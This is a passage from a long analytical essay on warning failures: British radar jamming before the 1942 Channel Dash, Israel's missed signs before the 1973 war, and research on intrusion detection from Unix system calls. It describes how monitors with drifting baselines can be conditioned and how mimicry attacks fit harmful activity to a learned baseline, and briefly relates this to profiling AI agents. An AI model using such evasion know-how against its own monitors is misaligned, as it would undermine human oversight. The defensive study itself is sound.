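Accounts differ on how the Germans conditioned the operators. In the US Army's version, General Wolfgang Martini, the head of the German air force's signals service, had the British stations jammed at the same time every day until the operators blamed the atmosphere. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* describes noise that rose gradually over three days. In Byford's account, Martini gradually increased the length and strength of the jamming over two weeks because a sudden increase would have alerted the British. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) describes low-power jamming that began in early February and slowly grew stronger.

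The gradual build-up over about two weeks has the best support. It fits the official history's description of intermittent jamming "for some weeks", which is hard to reconcile with only three days. Jamming at a fixed hour each day would also be intermittent, but only the US Army's manual mentions this, as a brief example in a chapter about deception in general. Byford and the RAF wrote long after the event and may have drawn on the same earlier accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent witnesses.

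The well-known atmospheric explanation is also uncertain. According to the official history, the British ignored the jamming because they were used to it, and the history does not mention the atmosphere. Perhaps some operators thought the interference was natural, while others recognised it as jamming but no longer cared. These mistakes need different remedies. Operators who blame the atmosphere need a way to tell natural noise from a transmitter, such as turning the aerial to see whether the noise comes from one direction. That test would not help operators who already know it is jamming, because what they need is a reason to ask what it is hiding.

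The government set up a board of inquiry under a judge, Mr Justice Bucknill. In March 1942, Clement Attlee told the House of Commons that the board's report contained too much technical detail to publish, and that its general findings revealed no serious deficiencies in foresight, co-operation or organisation (Hansard, 1942). The report came out in 1946, and *Derek Law's Bibliography* calls it the basic published source on the British side.

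The board was more critical than Attlee had implied. According to McMurtrie's *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped* (1946), a magazine summary of the report, the British took about two hours to understand the significance of the jamming, rather than the one hour given in the official history. The board also thought that No. 11 Group, which controlled the fighters in south-east England, had not been alert enough to the chance that the ships were coming out. If the British had understood the jamming sooner, they might have investigated some other radar plots and found the ships earlier.

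Even so, the jamming accounts for only part of the delay. By the RAF's account, the ships came within range of the coastal radar at about 8:00, so jamming could have hidden them for at most three and a half hours before the alarm. Earlier in the voyage, they had gone undetected because of darkness and the failed patrols.

### Aircraft that flew at 25 knots

The board was referring to plots of aircraft. Between 8:25 and 10:00, British radar showed German aircraft circling north of Le Havre. They were the ships' fighter escort, much as the Admiralty had forecast, but German aircraft were common there, so the plots caused little concern. Byford reports that the German air force flew 450 sorties between 22 January and 10 February to rehearse the operation. He describes these flights as practice, not as a ruse, but they may still have accustomed the British to German air activity over the Channel.

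One radar, a new Type 271 at Swingate on the cliffs above Dover, could still follow the ships. Its wavelength was about 10 centimetres, much shorter than that of the older coastal sets, and the German jammers probably did not cover it. The radar steadily tracked something moving north-east at 25 knots, which the British at first identified as air-sea rescue aircraft.

Squadron Leader Bill Igoe, the senior controller at the Biggin Hill fighter station, came on duty later that morning and did not accept this identification. He knew that the German ships might sail any day. A speed of 25 knots was about right for battleships, but too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for an aircraft. Even the Swordfish, the obsolete biplanes that attacked the ships that afternoon, flew at about 80 knots. Rescue aircraft circling over a dinghy make little headway, which may be why the explanation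 seemed plausible, but their plot would have stayed near the dinghy instead of moving steadily up the Channel.

Igoe used a simple dynamics model, comparing the speed of the radar plot with the speed expected of each possible source, and only warships matched closely. His test did not depend on how much noise was normal that month, so weeks of jamming had no effect on it. He telephoned a warning to No. 11 Group and sent up two Spitfires to look, which also gave him a check through a channel the Germans were not jamming.

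The RAF's article is a tribute to Igoe, published by one of its radar stations on the 80th anniversary, and it may give him too much credit. In the official history, which does not mention Igoe, No. 11 Group ordered a reconnaissance at 10:20 because of the aircraft plots. Two other Spitfires flew right over the battlecruisers at 10:42 while chasing German fighters, but their pilots did not report the sighting until they landed at 11:09. According to Byford, they were under orders to keep radio silence, and the official history adds that they were flying too low for a message to get through.

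Others had grown suspicious too. According to Byford, watch officers who worried about the unusual noise were called "scaremongers". When the coastal radar stations first reported unusual activity, Wing Commander Constable-Roberts at Dover had the six Swordfish armed. They were the only torpedo-bombers close at hand, and without his order they would have been even later.

### Explaining readings one at a time

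R. V. Jones's advice to watch an opponent through several channels works only if someone compares them. On the morning of 12 February, each reading had an innocent explanation. There had been jamming before, German aircraft often flew near Le Havre, the slow plot could have been a rescue flight, and the night patrols had found nothing. None was absurd, but for all of them to be true, several ordinary things had to happen on the same morning, in a week when the Admiralty expected the ships to sail.

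We can use invented figures to estimate how much is lost by judging the three readings separately. Suppose the chance of a passage that morning was 1 in 20, or odds of 1 to 19. Jamming and heavy air activity each occur on half of ordinary mornings, a steady 25-knot plot appears on one ordinary morning in 100, and all three are almost certain if the ships are passing. If the readings are independent, jamming and air activity together have a likelihood ratio of 4, which leaves the odds at about 5 to 1 against a passage. The 25-knot plot multiplies the odds by 100, to about 21 to 1 in favour. If jamming and air activity always occur together, perhaps because the Germans rehearse both at once, the odds are still more than 10 to 1 in favour.

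An operator who attributes the slow plot to a rescue flight replaces its likelihood ratio of 100 with 1, so the second radar leaves the odds at 5 to 1 against. With the second radar, though, the operator's explanation is specific enough to check. Unlike interference, which could explain almost any noisy screen, a rescue aircraft has to fly at a plausible speed, and this plot was too slow. If anyone at Swingate had asked how a rescue aircraft could stay in the air at 25 knots, they would have found the error without new equipment.

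The Type 271 also measured the ships' speed, which the Germans could not make routine. They could repeat the jamming and the fighter flights as often as they liked, using some electricity and fuel, but they could not send three large warships past Dover every few days until the British stopped noticing. According to the US Army's manual, a deception becomes more believable the more channels it controls. By that standard, the jamming and the aircraft plots were poor sources of warning because German preparations had made both familiar, while the ships' speed was a good one.

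By about noon a second new radar, a K-type set at the South Foreland gun battery, was tracking the ships through the jamming. The guns fired 33 rounds in poor visibility and missed. All six Swordfish were lost, and five of their eighteen crewmen survived. The inquiry doubted that the attacking forces could have crippled the ships even with immediate warning. But *Scharnhorst* struck a mine at 14:31 and stopped for a time, and the first bombers took three hours to get ready after the order to attack. Byford thinks that if the bombers had arrived even an hour earlier, some might have found her while she was stopped.

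## October 1973: war preparations presented as an exercise

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on the afternoon of 6 October 1973. Israel had watched both armies assemble for weeks, unlike the German ships in 1942, which darkness, jamming and faulty radar had helped to hide. Until about ten hours before the attack, Israel's military intelligence directorate believed that the Egyptians on the Suez Canal were holding an exercise and that the Syrians were on the defensive.

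In the 1967 war Israel had captured the Sinai peninsula, on the east bank of the canal, from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. It held both with few troops, because four-fifths of its army were reservists. Brookings' *Enigma*, whose author had worked with Israeli intelligence, lists 450 soldiers in 16 small forts along the canal and 290 tanks behind them. These troops had to hold out until the reservists arrived, so the plan depended on at least two days' warning. In 1972 the directorate had promised in writing that five or six days' warning was much more likely.

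### An exercise that looked like an invasion

Egypt had held large exercises every spring and autumn since 1968. It announced that the autumn exercise of 1973, Tahrir 41, would run from 1 to 7 October. The scenario was to cross the canal and conquer all of Sinai within a week, so the exercise required troops, guns, ammunition and bridges on the canal bank. The Egyptian army was plainly incapable of taking Sinai in a week, which made the plan look even less like one Egypt intended to carry out.

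With this cover story, Egypt could leave its army visible and hide only the purpose and the date, which it kept even from its own soldiers. According to Brookings, a survey of 4,000 captured Egyptians found that only one had known on 3 October that war would begin on the 6th, and 95% had learned of it on the morning of the 6th. An informant in an Egyptian regiment would have sincerely reported an exercise whether or not war was coming, so the report would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

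Egypt also displayed some routine activity. It called up about 140,000 reservists on 27 September and released many of them on 4 October, as if the exercise were winding down. The release did little to weaken Egypt's main fighting force, which consisted of regular soldiers. Until the morning of the attack, Israeli lookouts could see Egyptian soldiers fishing and swimming in the canal.

After the exercise in May 1973, many of the artillery units and much of the bridging equipment stayed near the canal, as did anti-aircraft missiles whose range reached into Sinai. This was an incongruity, because troops and equipment go home after a real exercise. Leaving them there also meant that Egypt had less to move in the autumn.

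### What military intelligence knew by 5 October

The directorate had a good explanation for most of what it saw:

- Convoys had been arriving at the canal for a week. The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment* describes lookouts watching the Egyptians raise their sand ramparts daily and, at dozens of points, prepare descents to the water for rubber boats. The directorate attributed all this to the exercise.
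- Aerial photographs of the Golan front showed 850 Syrian tanks deployed forward, compared with 250 six months earlier, and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles, compared with 2 in May. Israel had shot down 13 Syrian fighters on 13 September, and the directorate thought that Syria feared another attack.
- King Hussein of Jordan secretly met Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, on 25 September. He told her that the Syrian army was in position to attack and that he thought Egypt would co-operate. Five days later the CIA passed on more detail from him, including the number of Syrian divisions. Israeli officials dismissed the first warning as guesswork and the second as alarmist.
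- Soviet transport aircraft had landed in Egypt and Syria and begun to fly out the families of Soviet diplomats and advisers. Israel National News reports from the minutes of a General Staff meeting that Eli Zeira, the head of the directorate, did not know the purpose of 11 of these aircraft.

On 5 October, Zeira told the General Staff that the chances of an imminent war were "lower than low", according to The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*. The directorate circulated a written review the same day, conceding in paragraph 40 that the deployment on the canal looked like preparation for an attack. But it judged that Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, and concluded that Egypt probably did not intend to fight.

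That conclusion came from a theory that Israelis later called "the concept". It held that Egypt would not attack until it had long-range bombers to strike Israel's airbases and missiles to threaten its cities, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. The theory rested on excellent evidence. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser, spied for the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and had reported that President Sadat thought this way. But Marwan later reported that Sadat had changed his mind and now believed that anti-aircraft missiles could protect a shallow advance of about five miles into Sinai. In August the Soviet Union also supplied Egypt with Scud missiles that could reach Tel Aviv. By October, the concept was an outdated dynamics model of Egypt's decisions.

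### Weighing the signs

The table shows estimates of how much each sign should have counted, using illustrative probabilities. "No war" means that Egypt is holding an exercise and Syria is worried about Israel.

| Sign | Probability if war is days away | Probability if no war is coming | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian divisions massed on the canal | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Bridging equipment brought forward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
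| Egyptian soldiers fishing and swimming | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Syrian tanks and missiles far above the level in May | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Soviet families flown out of both countries | 0.4 | 0.01 | 40 |

The massed divisions were the most conspicuous sign, but they don't help distinguish war preparations from an exercise, because an exercise would have produced them too. If the signs are independent, the first four have a combined ratio of only about 3.4. Adding the Soviet departure raises it to 135.

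The conclusion also depends on the starting probability. By autumn 1973, about ten of these exercises had passed without an attack. A crude rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, (0 + 1) ÷ (10 + 2), gives 1 in 12. At the end of 1972, the directorate had put the probability that Egypt would try to cross the canal in 1973 much lower, at "close to zero".

| Starting probability of war | After the first four signs | After the Soviet departure |
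|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 23% | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 12% |

An analyst who initially put the probability of war at 1 in 1,000 could have weighed every sign correctly and still judged war unlikely on the evening of 5 October. More signs of the same kind would have raised the estimate only slowly. The analyst needed to check whether the reasons for the low initial estimate still held.

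The ratio of 40 may be too high, because the Soviet Union could have had other reasons to evacuate. Sadat had expelled Soviet advisers in 1972 without going to war, and in 1973 the Soviet Union might have feared an Israeli strike on Syria. If the chance of such an evacuation without an Arab attack was 0.1 instead of 0.01, the ratio falls to 4, and the analyst who starts at 1 in 12 ends at 55%. But neither a quarrel with Egypt nor fear of a strike on Syria would alone explain evacuations from both Cairo and Damascus. Brookings argues that the Soviet Union had no reason to evacuate Egypt if Tahrir 41 was only an exercise.

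Egypt did not control the Soviet evacuation. Sadat and President Assad of Syria had told the Soviet ambassadors that war was imminent, and Sadat later complained that the evacuation showed a "total lack of confidence in us". At 4:45 p.m. on 5 October, the directorate received an urgent four-sentence message explaining the departure, but the official estimate still did not change. The message was probably the report Brookings describes, in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow said that the Soviets expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack.

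### False alarms

In April 1973 Marwan warned that war would begin in mid-May. Israel called up some reservists and moved units forward, although Zeira's directorate rated an attack very unlikely. No attack came, and Zeira's reputation grew. On 3 October his deputy, Aryeh Shalev, reminded Meir that the directorate had been right in May.

Being right in May was weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who predicts "no war" before every exercise is right until one of them is cover for an attack. It is also unclear whether the alarm in May was false, since Egypt may have intended to attack then and the Israeli alert may have helped to dissuade it.

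*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, a CIA study of June 1981, used historical cases to examine whether false alerts help an attacker. According to the summary in the US Army's deception manual, surprise followed in 92% of cases when false alerts were combined with other deception, and in 67% when deception did not include false alerts. The manual also cites 23 cases with both false alerts and deception, and surprise followed in all of them.

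As worded, the 92% and the 100% describe the same combination, so at least one label must be wrong. The figures would be consistent if the 92% covered all cases with false alerts and the 100% covered only the 23 that also involved other deception. Even then, 23 successes in a row would not establish a rate near 100%, because a true rate of 88% would produce such a run about one time in 20. The manual gives no counts for the other two percentages, so readers cannot tell how much of the gap is due to chance.

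A more basic limit is that the sample includes only attacks. The study can therefore estimate how often attackers who first raise false alarms achieve surprise, but not how often a mobilisation leads to an attack, which Israel needed to know. Attackers who had time to stage false alerts may also have planned better in other ways. The figures fit the idea that false alarms make defenders less alert, but they do not measure the size of the effect.

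### Five analysts out of six

On 5 October, five of the directorate's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. None of the politicians and commanders who read the review knew this; they saw only the estimate in paragraph 40.

If the five analysts had put the probability at 80% and the sixth at 5%, their average would have been about 68%. Averaging helped in Mandel and colleagues' experiment with fictional tribes, and here Meir would have learned more even from a count of five to one than from the word "low". The six had seen much of the same evidence, so the five warnings were not independent, but the disagreement alone was reason to treat the official estimate as uncertain.

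Dissent also failed to reach the review. Zusia Keniezer, who ran the directorate's Jordan desk, had listened in on Hussein's conversation with Meir. He told Shalev that it meant war with both Egypt and Syria, and Shalev called him an alarmist. Secrecy made it harder for others to support him. His counterpart on the Syrian desk did not routinely see information from the king, and nobody had told the intelligence officer of Israel's Northern Command about the conversation. The Mossad had no authority to challenge the directorate's estimates, and its head, Zvi Zamir, was not invited to Meir's meeting on 3 October.

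Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, offer a psychological explanation based on the need for cognitive closure, which is the desire for a firm answer and an aversion to ambiguity. Zeira certainly disliked ambiguous estimates, but his temperament mattered so much only because the government received no other estimate.

American intelligence could have provided a second opinion. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern at the NSA concluded in September that war was imminent, and others there gradually came to agree. But the rules did not allow the agency to issue finished assessments, and the CIA was sceptical when the intern briefed it on 4 October. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes an official American review from that December, which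 called the intelligence before the war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate". James Schlesinger, then the US defence secretary, later said that the Americans had assumed "the Israelis know best". To the extent that the Americans deferred to Israel's assessment, their agreement with it was not independent evidence.

Zeira also had listening devices inside Egypt that Israeli leaders counted on to warn them of a surprise attack. According to Brookings, he chose not to switch on some of his most sensitive systems. According to other accounts, the devices ran for only a few hours, several days before the war, and picked up nothing unusual. The silence reassured Israel's leaders. Suppose the devices had a 90% chance of detecting war preparations over a full week but only a 5% chance over a few hours. A silent week should have lowered the leaders' estimate of the odds of war by 90%, but a few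 silent hours should have lowered it by only 5%.

### Egyptian deception or Israeli preconceptions

Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* gives the Egyptian view that careful planning caused the surprise and the confusion in Israel's command. Egyptian planners used press interviews with Israeli leaders to learn what Israel believed, then spread reports that Egypt's equipment was in poor repair and that Egypt and Syria had fallen out. Israel's official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, instead blamed a "doctrinaire adherence" to the concept.

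The two explanations overlap, because deceivers usually build on what their opponents already believe. The US Army's manual reports that they did so in 110 of 131 historical cases (84%), and that surprise was more likely when they did. But the review of 5 October helps to separate the two explanations. In paragraph 40, the directorate accepted that the deployment looked offensive, but dismissed the danger because of Egypt's supposed view of the balance of forces, not because of the exercise. The directorate also explained away the Syrian build-up, which Tahrir 41 did not cover. The staged calm did not convince the five analysts, or General Albert Mendler, who commanded the armoured division in Sinai and thought that the preparations "smelled of war".

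On this evidence, the concept did more than the show at the canal to keep the estimate low, and Egyptian secrecy probably did too. If thousands of officers had known the date a week earlier, some would probably have talked about it where Israel could hear, and Israel would have found such talk much harder to explain away than bridges.

Zeira later argued that Marwan was a double agent who had fed Israel the concept, which would make deception the main cause after all. Repeated Mossad reviews concluded that he was not, and Brookings agrees. Marwan's final warning gave the hour of the attack as 6 p.m. instead of 2 p.m., but this is weak evidence against him because Egypt had long favoured 6 p.m. and settled on 2 p.m. with Syria only on 3 October.

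### From warning to action

Marwan's warning finally changed the estimate. He contacted the Mossad in the early hours of 5 October, and Zamir flew to London to meet him that night. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that a telephone call woke Meir with the news at 3:50 a.m. on 6 October, and that Marwan put the chance of an attack at 99%. According to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*, Zamir's full telegram replaced the estimate of "low probability" with near certainty.

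Marwan had heard that Egypt's national airline was moving its aircraft to Libya, and he knew from the war plans that an attack would follow within a day, though he did not know the exact timing. He had given Israel detailed Egyptian war plans, so its analysts might have drawn the same conclusion if they had been watching the airline.

Israel's leaders did not act immediately even when they were nearly certain of an attack. Shortly before 6 a.m. the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, told the army not to order a general mobilisation based on Marwan's report, though he allowed a partial call-up. Meir ordered a larger one at a cabinet meeting at 9 a.m. and ruled out striking first. When the attack began five hours later, most reserve units were not ready.

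Mobilising is worthwhile when the probability of war is above *C* ÷ *L*, where *C* is the cost of mobilising and *L* is the loss it would prevent if war came. If that loss is 50 times the cost, the threshold is 2%. In the table of starting probabilities, the analyst who began at 1 in 100 had already reached 3% before the Soviet families left. With a 2% threshold, "low probability" would not have justified leaving the reservists at home. But following the same rule might also mean mobilising for many harmless exercises, and Israeli officials did not want to keep raising false alarms.

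A smaller response is worthwhile at a lower probability of attack. Dayan thought war unlikely, but after Hussein's warning he visited the Golan and ordered part of the 7th Armoured Brigade there. The rest of the brigade followed on 5 October. It doubled the number of Israeli tanks on the Golan to 177, and Syria attacked with 1,400. Brookings credits the move with saving the Israeli position there.

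## Intrusion detection from Unix system calls

A busy computer records thousands of ordinary sessions, whereas Israel's analysts could compare the Egyptian deployment of October 1973 with only about ten earlier exercises. In 1987 Dorothy Denning, then a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, proposed using session records to find intruders. Her paper *An Intrusion-Detection Model* describes a monitor that keeps a profile of each user's normal activity, such as how often they log in, how many wrong passwords they type and how much processor time they use. In one version, the monitor raises an alarm when a value lies more than *d* standard deviations from its average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1 ÷ *d*² of normal values lie that far out, whatever their distribution. For *d* = 4 the limit is one in 16, although for most real data the actual share is much smaller.

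Mutz, Valeur and colleagues explain in *Anomalous System Call Detection* (2006) that researchers turned from profiling users to profiling programs because users' behaviour often changes suddenly, which makes it hard to profile. Many early monitors let each profile drift along with the user's habits, which exposed them to the same conditioning as a radar station with a moving baseline. AI agents that take on a new kind of task every hour are likely to be as hard to profile as people.

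### Recording a program's normal calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues looked for something steadier to measure. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own proteins from foreign ones, and chose system calls as the computer's equivalent of proteins. A *system call* is a request from a running program to the operating system, for example to open a file, send data or start another program. A program that makes no system calls can do little damage. Unix had about 180 kinds of system call.

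The researchers watched only programs that run with an administrator's powers, because an intruder who takes over one of these can control the whole machine. These programs also repeat a few fixed jobs and their code rarely changes, so their system calls should keep appearing in the same short sequences. A break-in often makes the program run a rarely used part of its code, or code that the intruder supplied, which should produce unfamiliar sequences of calls.

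The monitor records a program's calls during normal operation, slides a fixed-length window along the record and builds a database of every sequence that appears in the window. It then slides the same window along a new record and counts the sequences that are not in the database.

Suppose a small program copies two files and makes these ten calls: open, read, write, write, close, open, read, write, close, exit. A window of three calls has eight positions. The sequence "open, read, write" appears twice, so the database holds seven distinct sequences. On a later run, the seventh call is "chmod", which changes a file's permissions, instead of "read".

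| Window | Normal run | Later run | In the database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open, read, write | open, read, write | yes |
| 2 | read, write, write | read, write, write | yes |
| 3 | write, write, close | write, write, close | yes |
| 4 | write, close, open | write, close, open | yes |
| 5 | close, open, read | close, open, chmod | no |
| 6 | open, read, write | open, chmod, write | no |
| 7 | read, write, close | chmod, write, close | no |
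| 8 | write, close, exit | write, close, exit | yes |

Three of the eight windows are new, so the mismatch rate is 38%. A harmless run can have a higher rate. If somebody copies an empty file, the program might call only open, read, close and exit. Neither of the two windows in that run is in the database, so the mismatch rate is 100%. The method therefore depends on how much of the program's normal work the training record covers.

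### Intrusions and mismatch rates

The main test program in 1996 was sendmail, which delivered mail on most Unix machines. The researchers sent 112 artificial messages through it, varying features such as length, content and forwarding. Hardly any new patterns appeared after about the first 3,000 calls, and more than 1.5 million calls produced a database of about 1,500 entries. For other common programs, 5% to 32% of patterns did not match this database, so the baseline was specific to sendmail.

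The 1996 version stored pairs of calls rather than whole windows, recording which calls had followed each call one place later, two places later and so on. *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) switched to exact sequences of ten calls. Sendmail used 53 kinds of call, which could form about 10¹⁷ such sequences, but its normal operation produced 1,318.

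The 1998 paper also added a measure of how unfamiliar a sequence is. It is the number of places where a new sequence differs from the most similar one in the database, divided by the window length. The score for a record is the highest value found in it. In the example above, each new window differs from a stored one in one place out of three, so the score is 0.33. Unlike a percentage, this score does not shrink when a brief attack is followed by hours of normal work.

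| Event | Result | Mismatched pairs, 1996 (window of 6) | Mismatched sequences, 1998 (window of 10) | Highest score, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail program made to add text to a protected file | break-in | 4.1% | 25% | 0.6 |
| Memory overflow through the system log | break-in | 1.5–4.2% | 17–30% | 0.7 |
| Misuse of an old mail-decoding feature | break-in | 0.3% | 1–2% | 0.2–0.5 |
| File overwritten through the print queue | break-in | 1.4% | 9% | 0.5 |
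| Badly configured file-transfer server | break-in | not tested | 38% | 0.7 |
| Attack script sm565a | failed | 0.4% | 22% | 0.6 |
| Attack script sm5x | failed | 1.7% | 33% | 0.6 |
| Two accounts forwarding mail to each other | error | 1.8% | 10–18% | 0.4–0.6 |

Much of the increase in the 1998 percentages comes from counting whole windows instead of pairs of calls, so it does not mean that the method had become several times more sensitive. A call that the program never normally makes causes mismatches in ten windows of ten calls, but in only two pairs at each distance. For a long record, counting windows therefore gives about five times the mismatch rate for the same event.

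Every break-in produced mismatches, but the mismatch rate was a poor guide to harm. In 1996 the decoding attack, which let an outsider alter files, had a mismatch rate of 0.3%, while the forwarding loop, which involved no intruder, had a rate of 1.8%. A threshold low enough to catch the attack would also have flagged the loop. Hofmeyr and colleagues considered flagging loops useful, because administrators want to know about them too, but an administrator could not tell from the rate alone whether somebody had broken in.

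### False alarms at MIT

The 1996 experiments could not produce a false-alarm rate. Whenever a normal test message caused a mismatch, the researchers added the new pattern to the database, so normal mail always ended up with no mismatches. For the 1998 paper, they recorded the printing program lpr in everyday use on 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where people printed 2,766 jobs in two weeks.

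The researchers built a database from 700 randomly chosen print jobs, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. On average, about one print job in 100 set off a false alarm, or two a day. With 1,400 training jobs, about a week's worth, the rate fell to one a day. When they instead trained on the first 700 jobs in date order, as a real installation would have to, they got only six false alarms in the remaining 2,066 jobs. Three of the six came from a machine that was missing a file needed for printing, a fault that needed fixing anyway.

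These rates are probably too favourable. The researchers set the alarm threshold just low enough to catch the print-queue attack, the only attack on lpr they had. That attack was conspicuous, with about 11,000 mismatches. Catching an attack with fewer mismatches might have required a lower threshold, which would have raised more false alarms. The rates also cover only one program, lpr. If 50 programs had each raised two false alarms a day, the laboratory would have had 100 a day to investigate.

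The training record also had to be free of attacks, or they would have been recorded in the database as normal behavior. At MIT, the researchers could rule out the print-queue attack because it needs about 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, and the laboratory never printed more than 200 a day. They could not check for attacks they did not know about.

Only 29% of the sequences recorded at MIT also appeared in a second recording, from one machine at the University of New Mexico, although the program and operating system were the same. A database from one site would therefore raise many false alarms at the other. The print-queue attack, however, produced 16 unfamiliar sequences at New Mexico and the same 16 plus one more at MIT.

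### Checking arguments and program state

The method tracked the order of calls but ignored their timing and *arguments*, the details that accompany a call, such as the name of the file to open. Its inventors also expected it to miss an intruder who logs in with somebody else's password. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry attacks on host-based intrusion detection systems*, showed that an attacker can make a harmful sequence of calls fit such a baseline.

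One reply was to check the arguments. Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues (2003), in *On the Detection of Anomalous System Call Arguments*, introduced this approach, and Mutz and colleagues developed it further. One of their tests uses Chebyshev's inequality, much as Denning had. If the file names that a program opens have an average length of μ characters and a variance of σ², a longer name of *l* characters gets the score

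σ² ÷ (*l* − μ)²

which is an upper limit on the probability of a normal name deviating that far from the average. Suppose the average is 30 characters and the standard deviation is 10. A name of 50 characters scores 100 ÷ 400 = 0.25, which is unremarkable. A name of 330 characters scores 100 ÷ 90,000, or about 0.001. Normal names rarely exceed 100 characters, while some attacks leave names several hundred characters long. Other tests look at features such as the mix of characters, and a Bayesian network combines the scores, which often contradict one another.

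Mutz and colleagues reported that their approach detected attacks better than earlier methods. But it assumes that an attack makes the arguments substantially different from normal ones, and it ignores the order of the calls. Tandon and Chan checked both order and arguments. According to *The Evolution of System-call Monitoring* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and Somayaji, 2008), this caught more attacks but ran four to ten times more slowly.

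Another response was to record the state of the program when it makes each call. In 2001 Sekar and colleagues added where in the program's code each call came from, which distinguished a "write" in the code that delivers mail from one in an error routine. This improved detection, reduced false alarms and produced a stable baseline about ten times sooner. Later systems added the chain of functions that led to the call, and *Exploiting Execution Context for the Detection of Anomalous System Calls* (Mutz, Robertson and colleagues, 2007) also used this kind of context.

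Researchers also tried analysing a program's code instead of training a monitor on its behaviour. They worked out every sequence of calls the program could make and raised an alarm only for impossible sequences, so legitimate behaviour should never trigger one. An early version took more than an hour to process a single sendmail transaction, though later ones were much faster. A more lasting drawback is that the monitor accepts everything the code allows, including dangerous features that nobody at the site uses. Inoue and Somayaji (2006) point out in *What Happened to Anomaly Detection?* that most of the attacks in the 1996 paper exploited coding errors and such features. A baseline learned from normal use can flag these attacks because normal users don't use those features.

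Inoue and Somayaji argue more generally that defenders had concentrated too much on disguised attacks. They say the newer systems resisted disguise but needed more training, raised more false alarms or detected a narrower range of attacks. In the pair method, for example, 53 kinds of call and six distances give 6 × 53² possible pairs, or about 17,000. There are 100 times as many if the monitor also distinguishes ten kinds of argument for each call. Most never occur, but the monitor needs a longer training record to see all the normal ones. Sekar's system avoided much of this extra training because a given place in the code usually makes only one kind of call. Somayaji had helped to invent the original method, and he and Inoue concede that false-alarm rates are hard to compare from published data.

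Comparing the systems fairly was a problem throughout. In *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*, Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter (1999) tested several ways of modelling the same kind of record, from simple lists of sequences to statistical models, and found that the choice of data affected the results much more than the choice of model.

Defenders could also reduce the harm from false alarms. Somayaji's system, pH, slowed suspicious programs down instead of stopping them. An isolated mismatch caused a delay too short to notice, while a cluster of mismatches caused exponentially longer delays, up to hours or days for a real attack. Many network connections time out long before that. Dayan's partial reinforcement of the Golan followed similar reasoning. Sana Security sold a product based on system-call monitoring. The product blocked unfamiliar calls that would change files, and it used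 the calls' arguments to reduce false alarms. It also had a separate defence against injected code.

### Why companies rarely used learned detectors

Few other products followed. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, who built and ran network monitors in Berkeley, asked why organisations so rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning. Researchers had published many such detectors by then, and machine learning already worked well for spam filtering and product recommendations.

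Part of their answer is that machine learning works best when it has examples of every category it must recognise. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity and must treat everything else as suspect. This is safe only in a "closed world", where the examples cover everything normal. Network traffic is far too diverse for that. Its volume and mix of applications can change greatly within seconds, and faulty but harmless software constantly produces unusual traffic. Averaging over hours makes traffic more regular but can hide a brief attack. This objection applies less to sendmail, whose normal activity fitted into 1,318 sequences of system calls.

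Sommer and Paxson also thought that intrusion detection could tolerate far fewer errors than most other uses of machine learning. A shopper can ignore a poor book recommendation, but an analyst may spend hours on a false alarm, and a missed break-in can do serious damage.

Even a correct report of an anomaly may be of little use. An operator needs to know whether the activity is an attack or breaks the site's rules, and a detector trained only on normal traffic has no information about either. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap. The forwarding loop is an example from system calls. Gates and Taylor had distinguished "anomalous" from "malicious" four years earlier, but Sommer and Paxson stressed that, in practice, somebody has to work out what every alarm means.

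Their last objection was that researchers lacked good test data. Organisations seldom share real traffic because it contains private information, so researchers kept using public data from a network that a US military research programme had simulated in the late 1990s. By 2010 this data was badly out of date, and a detector could score well on it by relying on quirks of the simulation.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning to choose a narrow task, to know which attacks they wanted to find, and to work out why a detector succeeds or fails. Watching the system calls of one mail program is close to the kind of narrow task they recommended.

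### Evaluations in 2026

Diverse normal activity still causes false alarms. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested detectors that build a graph of which programs touched which files and network addresses. On one industrial machine, new file names, commands and addresses appeared every day. After training on one day's records, the detectors raised many false alarms over the following week. The paper classed the false-alarm rate of one detector, Kairos, as low because it stayed under 12%.

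For two of the detectors, about half the false alarms came from activity that was rare but had appeared in the training data. The 1996 method would not have flagged these events, because it checks only whether a pattern has occurred before, not how often. The other false alarms came from activity that was new to the machine, or from changes in the meaning of names and commands. A single day also provides very little training data. At MIT, doubling the training data had halved the false alarms, although more data cannot help with activity that is new every day.

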